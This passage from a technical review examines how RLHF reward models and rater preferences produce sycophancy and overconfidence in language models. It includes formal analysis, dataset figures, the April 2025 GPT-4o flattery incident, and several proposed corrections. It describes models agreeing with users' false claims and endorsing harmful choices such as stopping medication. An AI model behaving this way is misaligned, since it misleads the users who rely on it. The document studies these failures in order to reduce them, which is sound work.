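PPO-M has a similar weakness because it learns from preference labels. If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, some wrong answers will be labeled as chosen, and the reward model will learn to prefer versions of them that express high confidence. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in quality scores removes pairs that were hard to rank, but not mistakes that the raters or scoring models were sure about.

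Where answers can be checked, developers can replace the reward model's score with the result of the check, but the reward formula still affects how much confidence the policy learns to state. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being right. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in $s$, so if right answers score as far above the average as wrong ones score below it, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating 10 out of 10. A Brier-type reward subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence, on a 0-to-1 scale, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is 0.40 for stating 10 and 0.24 for stating 6, so the policy does best by stating its actual chance of being right.

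*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several such rewards on small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was well calibrated after training with Brier-type rewards, while rewards closer to a correctness-only reward produced more overconfidence. The trend was similar for two other models, apart from one run with many badly formatted answers.

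A well-designed reward can still fail if the policy almost always states high confidence, since training can only reward confidence levels that the policy produces. The same limit slowed the spread of bold text under offline DPO. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a preliminary training stage that uses the policy's own sampled answers to set confidence targets and spread its stated confidence over a wider range. This improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks.

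*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes penalizing the gap between a model's internal probability for its answer and whether that answer is correct. This requires correctness labels, which the paper notes are usually unavailable in open-ended generation. It suggests using agreement among repeated answers, or among several models, as a substitute. Agreement could catch unstable guesses, but it would give high confidence to a mistake that the model repeats every time or that all the models share.

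## How a preference for agreement enters the reward and grows in training

Agreement with the user, like confidence, should raise an answer's score only when the facts support it. Much of the research on how reward models handle this builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants and found agreement sycophancy in all of them. When users suggested a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

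### What raters reward in ordinary conversations

They used HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between two assistant answers, published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choice from these labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

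Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the bonus for that feature, as in a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a sum of bonuses. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score bonus of about 0.24.

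The ranking slightly overstates the role of agreement, because its reported effect combines two features (matching the user's stated beliefs and matching implied ones), while each of the other effects covers only one. More importantly, truthfulness also helped an answer win. When the user's claim is false, the reward favors agreeing over correcting the user only if the bonus for agreement is larger than the bonus for truth, and an average over all kinds of conversation doesn't show whether it is.

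*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted conversations by whether the user's claim was valid. An LLM labeled the claims and rated how far each answer agreed with them, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labelers in 92% of 299 examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by people in five countries, designed to capture diverse values.

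| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is often appropriate. The HH-RLHF figures mostly support this conclusion, which weakens the case Sharma and colleagues made from the same dataset. The Chatbot Arena figures support it less well, since their largest gap is for invalid claims. The figures are also simple counts that don't control for length or politeness, and some cells may contain little more than 100 pairs, so individual figures could be off by 10 points or more.

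Even a dataset that rewards agreement only with true claims could produce a biased reward model. The model can learn that rule only if it can distinguish true claims from false ones. If it can't, a general bonus for agreement may give the most accurate predictions it can make.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that diamonds form from coal, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that agrees with the user to two kinds of truthful answer. The short kind only said something like "I don't think that's right," while the longer kind explained why the claim was wrong.

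The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to the short denial 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a detailed paragraph would probably beat a one-line reply on almost any subject. The reward model usually preferred the longer correction to the agreeing answer, but it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, meaning the claims that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

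The hardest of the eight groups contained about 33 misconceptions, so 45% is roughly 15 cases. A few of its entries are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The comparison also favored the agreeing answers by design, because the researchers used a related reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates but did not select the truthful answers this way. The result therefore shows how the reward model handles unusually convincing falsehoods.

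Five crowdworkers compared each answer that agreed with a misconception with a truthful explanation, without looking anything up. They also tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so the experiment measured whether persuasive text could mislead an outsider, not whether people like to hear that they are right. More labels from similar raters would not fix these mistakes, because the raters lack the knowledge to spot them.

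### Stronger optimization, mixed results

If the reward model sometimes prefers agreement, optimizing against it might produce more agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this by measuring three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user likes it, answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's guess, and mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and tracked two models through reinforcement learning.

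| Measure | Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | no decrease reported | rose | rose |
| Answer | fell | no increase reported | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |

The same reward model lowered mimicry under best-of-N sampling, but mimicry rose during the training of Claude 2. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed.

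Researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for the truth regardless of the user's own opinion and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the Claude 2 reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish many of these answers from sycophantic ones, but did not score them highly enough by default.

In another test, they instructed a model to argue for the misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers for each. On the hardest group, a perfect selector, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, still returned a sycophantic answer for about 25% of misconceptions. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model returned one for about 75%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

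### When optimization increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training raises or lowers agreement. In the formulas below, β is the KL coefficient, the inverse of the paper's β.

Take a question $x$ in which the user states something false. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ reweights each answer of the starting model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and the rate of agreement changes by

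$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the change in agreement has the same sign as the covariance. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to get larger weights than its other answers.

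Because an answer either agrees or doesn't, the formula simplifies. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of its agreeing and correcting answers. The optimized policy then agrees at the rate

$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $m_1 > m_0$.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0. At β = 1, $m_1$ is $e$, or about 2.72, and $m_0$ is 1. The new agreement rate is 0.815/(0.815 + 0.7), or 54%. At β = 0.5 it would be 76%. A model that started by agreeing only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% at β = 1, so a reward gap of this size produces little agreement in a model that already corrects nearly all false claims.

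Under weak optimization, meaning a large β, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and only average scores matter:

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=0]$$

Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones (the mean-gap condition). In the example, the approximation gives 51% instead of 54%.

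Under strong optimization, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. To put numbers on a general example from Shapira and colleagues, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.5 higher on average. Under weaker optimization (β = 10), agreement rises from 30% to 31%, as the average gap predicts. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), it falls from 30% to 7%, because excellent corrections now make up most of the answers.

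A similar result holds for best-of-N. If $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$, selection changes the rate of agreement by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$. When $N$ is large, $U^{N-1}$ is near zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the change depends on how common agreement is among those answers.

The theory may explain the mixed results of 2023. The covariance depends on the starting model's answers as well as on the reward, so the same reward model can reduce agreement when used to select among one model's answers and increase agreement when used to train another model.

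### How raters create the gap

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, a gap between agreeing and correcting answers has to come from the raters' choices. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, compare the two groups directly. For each such pair, let $P$ be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the bias as the average log-odds:

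$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B$ equals the mean gap $\Delta$. The gap of 1 in the worked example would arise if raters preferred the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters only roughly, only a large enough bias guarantees a positive gap.

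The gap can be negative even when most raters favor agreement, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd, for instance because they endorse a dangerous dose of a drug, and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, averaging −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average, and weak optimization reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when raters favor agreement in nearly all comparisons.

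The exception does not reliably hold when a developer optimizes hard. With the same scores and β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. The optimized policy almost never gives the absurd answers, so their low scores no longer offset the small advantage of the ordinary agreeing answers.

Raters may favor agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the belief. They may also share the user's belief and choose the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause makes the bias worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

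People may favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, and the Chatbot Arena figures are compatible with this. Visitors there, who vote on answers to questions they asked, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. That preference was much weaker in HH-RLHF, whose raters Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as crowdworkers in a simulated user role. However, the two datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, and across all claims the preference for agreement was stronger in HH-RLHF. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to independent raters.

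### Measuring the gap in three reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are using public test questions from Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 128 answers, 64 with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) to support the user's position and 64 with one to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

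The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models therefore scored the correction higher on most prompts, and optimization should reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

The percentage is a rough estimate because the two sets of instructions may have changed more than agreement. An answer written to support the user could also be warmer or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some of the prompts contain no clear falsehood, such as one that asks the assistant for its favorite color and suggests blue. The paper also lists a version in which the user suggests the correct answer, and it's unclear whether the 30 to 40% includes those cases. The three reward models are small, and Fein and colleagues have measured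 agreement in newer ones.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Some relationship was almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The result is still useful because a gap measured on deliberately one-sided answers from one model also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

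A PPO-trained version of that second model was more sycophantic than its starting point. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, because it is a single model that somebody else trained. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would cancel the increase, but they did not train a policy with it.

### Agreement can enter through a grading rubric

Such a gap can also come from LLM judges, which many developers use to score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether harmless-sounding values could make such a judge favor agreement. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

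The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each of 20 such rubrics and on 20 counterparts that favored the opposite value. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. The difference between the paired groups grew throughout training:

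| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

All 20 pairs differed in the same direction at the end. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric can introduce the bias and that training amplifies it, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

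### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained of excessive praise. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. The model was therefore agreeing with bad decisions as well as flattering users. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

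OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Willison called the explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, described the reward signals and the tests.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

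Under the mean-gap condition, the weight given to user ratings can determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1.5 points above corrections. If user ratings have 20% of the total weight, the combined gap is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, and training reduces agreement. If they have 50%, the gap is −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, and training increases it. For a starting model that agrees with false claims 30% of the time, the idealized rate at β = 0.1 is 0.3% in the first case and 84% in the second, though only the weights differ. These weights are invented because OpenAI has not given the real ones in either account.

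OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The company says that its offline evaluations looked good but that none of those it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI measures these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If those ratings favor agreement, a more agreeable model will score better in both training and testing. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

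Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let behavioral problems, including those of personality and deception, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight, offer some versions to volunteers before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. That might correct for praise that users tire of, but users who never discover their own mistake could stay satisfied with an answer that endorsed it.

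Outsiders could observe the flattery while the update was live, and the rollback was public. They could also compare the behavior with OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document has a section against sycophancy.

The causal explanation is much harder to check. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". Neither account compares models trained with and without the new user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, as in the author-coupling conjecture, but the incident doesn't test that conjecture because OpenAI made several changes at once.

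OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect. In an independent test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the increase with ChatGPT's actual memory could be quite different.

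In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback solved the problem. Outsiders can run these tests on any version OpenAI releases, but they can't directly confirm that OpenAI now blocks launches over sycophancy, because they can't see the candidates it rejects.

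## Corrections aimed at agreement with the user

Many users are right, so a correction for agreement shouldn't penalize an answer for confirming a true claim. Five attempts between 2024 and 2026 handle this in different ways. They also differ in whether they remove stock phrases, a warm or harsh tone, or real deference to a user's mistake.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a detector from the reward model's own internal states. Their probe is a single linear layer trained to classify answers as sycophantic or not. Its output $S$ is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, and they subtract it from the reward $R$:

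$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

The probe needed only about 400 labeled answers. The first 100 came from survey questions on which the user states an opinion, and any agreement counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on these alone would also penalize agreeing that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added 100 answers to questions with a known solution, in which the user says whether a film review is positive or negative. For these they used a narrower rule:

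| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
| **Answer is wrong** | Just wrong | Sycophantic |

They also wanted only reviews that Llama 2 could classify correctly when the user gave no opinion, since a model that agrees out of ignorance is mistaken rather than sycophantic. The remaining data were 106 answers to open questions, such as whether we should agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and 92 comments on poems. The probe classified 94% of held-out answers correctly.

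The researchers sampled 32 comments on each of a set of poems and chose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation across the comments was 0.75 times the original reward's. A penalty that large can easily change which comment scores highest.

They tested the result on feedback sycophancy. A language model comments on the same poem three times, once with no opinion from the user, once after "I really like the poem" and once after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judges whether each of the last two comments is more positive than the first. The positivity gap is the share of poems where the "like" comment is more positive minus the share where the "dislike" comment is. For Starling-LM, an open model trained with RLHF, the shares were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. Most of that gap came from harsher comments when the user disliked the poem.

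In best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments, selecting with the open reward model UltraRM widened the gap as N increased, while selecting with the corrected reward narrowed it. A second reward model, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap without correction, and the penalty narrowed it further.

These results concern tone more than deference to the user on facts. In the poem data used to train the probe, the sycophantic comment is positive when the user likes the poem and negative when the user dislikes it, while the non-sycophantic comment is always neutral. The probe could therefore learn to favor neutral comments. Selecting more neutral comments whether the user likes or dislikes the poem would shrink the gap between the two cases without making the model a better judge of poetry. The test used new poems but the same task as the training data.

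The method takes little compute because the reward model doesn't have to be retrained, but the developer needs access to the model's internal states. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss in answer quality to future work.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

The 0.75 ratio is a rule of thumb. Shapira and colleagues derive how large a penalty must be if the only aim is to stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution among those that agree with a false claim no more often than the starting model does. That policy maximizes the usual objective with a fixed penalty λ subtracted from the reward of every agreeing answer.

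The size of λ follows from the condition that agreement rises when agreeing answers have a larger average weight, $m_1$, than correcting answers, $m_0$. Subtracting λ from the score of each agreeing answer multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The two averages are equal when $e^{-\lambda/\beta} m_1 = m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where β is again the KL coefficient. In the earlier example, training raised agreement with a false claim from 30% to 54%. There $m_1 = e$, $m_0 = 1$ and β = 1, so λ* is 1. With this penalty, agreeing answers score 0, the same as corrections, and the agreement rate returns to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7), or 30%.

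The penalty doesn't change the relative likelihood of any two corrections, or of any two agreeing answers. If one correction was twice as likely as another under ordinary training, it remains twice as likely. The penalty also doesn't remove the starting model's own sycophancy. A larger penalty of 2 in the same example would reduce agreement to 14%, but it would no longer be the smallest change that prevents an increase.

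The right λ can depend on how hard the developer optimizes. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, λ* is 0.37 at β = 10 but falls to zero under the harder optimization at β = 1, because the excellent corrections already reduce agreement. A developer who kept λ at 0.37 when moving to β = 1 would penalize agreement unnecessarily.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ for all prompts with false claims. This only keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time on each of two prompts. Agreeing answers score 2 points higher than corrections on the first prompt, and the two score the same on the second. At β = 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 holds the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on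 the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

Both versions apply the penalty only when the user's claim is false. Applying it to a true claim by mistake can make the policy contradict correct users more often than it did before training. Suppose a starting model agrees with a true claim 90% of the time and the reward model scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. Training at β = 1 raises agreement to 96%. A mistaken penalty of 1 cancels that gain, and a penalty of 2 lowers agreement to 77%.

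Somebody therefore has to know which claims are false. That's feasible for quiz questions with an answer key, but much harder for ordinary conversations. A system that could reliably spot false claims could also reward correct answers directly, which would reduce the need for a separate penalty for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman's results as empirical validation of the shared penalty, but the results support it only partially. The probe's penalty applies to every prompt, including requests for comments on poems, where there is no false claim. The spread of the rewards, rather than the formula, determines the penalty's strength.

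### Removing a planted phrase

Li and colleagues correct the reward model during its own training. Their method, called DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. Let $c$ be the reward model's prediction of which answer is better, $(x, y, \bar y)$ the question with its two answers, and $b$ a label for the unwanted feature. The method maximizes

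$$I(c;\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(c;\, b)$$

so that the prediction depends on the answers but reveals as little as possible about the feature.

Neither term can be computed exactly. For the first, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is enough, because lowering it raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The second relies on the fact that the prediction comes from the reward model's internal states $H$ and so can't contain more information about $b$ than they do. An auxiliary network $q$ guesses $b$ from $H$, and over a batch of $B$ pairs its guesses give an estimated upper bound:

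$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid H_i)\Big]$$

The first logarithm is for the pair's own label, and the second averages over the labels of all pairs in the batch. Suppose two labels are equally common and the network always gives the true one a probability of 90%. The estimate is then about 1.10. If the network can do no better than 50%, the estimate is zero. (The paper prints this loss with the opposite sign, which would make the feature easier to detect. This is presumably a misprint.)

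To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers planted a bias in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the pairs. In the main setting, they added it to the chosen answer in 70% of these pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 30%. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a Bradley-Terry model would learn a bonus for the sentence of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

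The adversarial test adds the sentence to the rejected answers in clean evaluation pairs. A reward model that favors answers containing the sentence will choose the wrong answer more often. The table gives percent accuracy without and with the sentence for models trained with it in 80% of pairs. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the internal states without targeting a specific feature.

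| Planted sentence in the chosen answer | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |
| 50% of the time | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 30% of the time | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |

In the first row, DIR nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. A model that ignored the sentence would be equally accurate with and without it, and by that standard InfoRM did better than DIR in the other two rows, although Li and colleagues treat high adversarial accuracy as success in every row. When the sentence was uninformative (50%), DIR was 4 points more accurate when the sentence marked the wrong answer, which suggests that DIR had learned to penalize it slightly. The paper's overall scores look like weighted averages of the two figures, so the tests with and without the sentence may use different questions,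 and a gap of a point or two means little.

The researchers also corrected for length and sycophancy together. With the sentence in 40% of pairs, the ordinary model's adversarial accuracy was 82.6%. Correcting only for the sentence raised it to 88.6%, but adding the length correction lowered it to 84.4%. With the sentence in 80% of pairs, the combined correction kept most of the gain. Training took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model. A correction can also be too strong. In their length experiments, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%.

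These results show that the method can weaken a reward model's preference for a fixed phrase. But the phrase is not a reliable sign of agreement, since an answer can open with "Yes, you are right." and then correct the user, or omit the phrase and accept a false claim. The training script also inserted the phrase itself, so no separate labelling was needed to identify which answers contained it.

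Someone would have to label each pair for real agreement, and removing all information about agreement would also be a mistake. If most users are right, correct answers agree with them more often than incorrect ones do. A reward model's predictions could then contain no information about agreement only if they left out some information about correctness.

### Using the answer without pressure as a reference

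Another way to avoid penalizing justified agreement is to ask what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no opinion. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward around such a reference answer. It distinguishes two failures, changing an answer because of social pressure, such as a claim to expertise, and ignoring the evidence the model is given. A model that always repeats the same answer avoids the first failure but not the second.

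The training data cover 800 questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion. Each question comes with two short texts, one supporting the user's opinion and one supporting the opposite. To apply pressure, the user states the opinion as a layperson, as a professional or as a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain. The reference for each text is the answer the model gave to the same question and text without this pressure.

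A separate language-inference model estimates whether one passage supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Its estimates supply most of the reward:

| Component | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Higher when the answer doesn't contradict the reference |
| Context fidelity | Higher when the answer follows from the reference |
| Position consistency | When the text opposes the user, higher if the answer follows from the reference and lower if it contradicts it |
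| Agreement penalty | Lower for hedging and for siding with the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | Higher when the answer follows from the reference, in mathematics and physics only |

The reward is a weighted sum of these five components. Context fidelity and factual correctness have the same formula, so on factual questions they act as one component with a larger weight, and the reward has only four distinct signals.

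The agreement penalty applies even when the text supports the user, so a justified agreement loses points that the other components must make up. This worked in the researchers' own tests. When the text supported the user, Llama 3.1 kept its stance in 97.9% of factual cases before training and 98.4% after. When the text opposed the user, it kept its stance in 95.1% before training and 97.1% after.

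The reference answer can be wrong. If a question has only one right answer, one of the two texts must argue for a wrong answer, and the reward still favors following that text. The method trains the policy to follow the supplied text over the user, which helps only when the text is reliable. It also treats expertise only as pressure, although a doctor's opinion about a drug is some evidence even without an argument.

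The researchers trained the policies in two stages, first on answers given without pressure and then with GRPO. The best evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' published tests, which use forms of pressure absent from the training data. The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is the difference in the rate of positive feedback between prompts that present the work as the user's own and prompts that don't.

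| Model | Accepts a suggested wrong answer | Gives in to "Are you sure?" | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 55.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1 → 61.2 | 4.7 → 1.2 | 9.3 → 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3 → 64.1 | 6.2 → 1.9 | 11.4 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4 → 53.1 | 1.8 → 0.7 | 4.8 → 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8 → 58.9 | 3.1 → 0.9 | 7.1 → 2.8 |

The first column measures deference on facts. The number of wrong suggestions Llama 3.1 accepted fell from 143 of 200 to 110, more than chance would explain, but every model still accepted more than half. The test includes no correct suggestions, so it can't show whether the trained policies became too reluctant to accept those. In the second column, the starting rates were very low compared with the 98% that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude 1.3, so there was little room for improvement.

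In a further test on Llama 3.1, the pressure was part of a story, such as a user reporting what a professor said. Resistance improved for appeals to authority and consensus, but not when users described their emotional investment in an opinion. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, the policies offered validation and evasive answers less often, but they accepted the user's framing and moral judgments as readily as before. The reward had trained them to resist authority but not to question premises, which is a different skill.

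The paper's own metrics deserve less weight. The main results treat a higher "context faithfulness" score as better, but in a check with artificial answers, completely sycophantic answers scored 0.75 and completely resistant ones scored 0.001. The main table also lists the same four results for the trained Llama 3.1 on factual questions and on opinions. In the test with 200 wrong suggestions, a single run can produce only multiples of 0.5%. The Llama 3.1 figures fit this, but those of the other four models don't, and may be averages over several runs.

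### Reading the weight on sycophancy

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy with a similar comparison, but kept the result as a separate item in the reward. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they turned it into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 items that varied enough to matter or that they wanted to adjust.

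To measure sycophancy, a grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance changed. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't penalized if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Nobody has to label the user's claim as true or false. However, the method requires extra generation and grading for each candidate, and it can't detect mistakes that the model makes even without the user's opinion.

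The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

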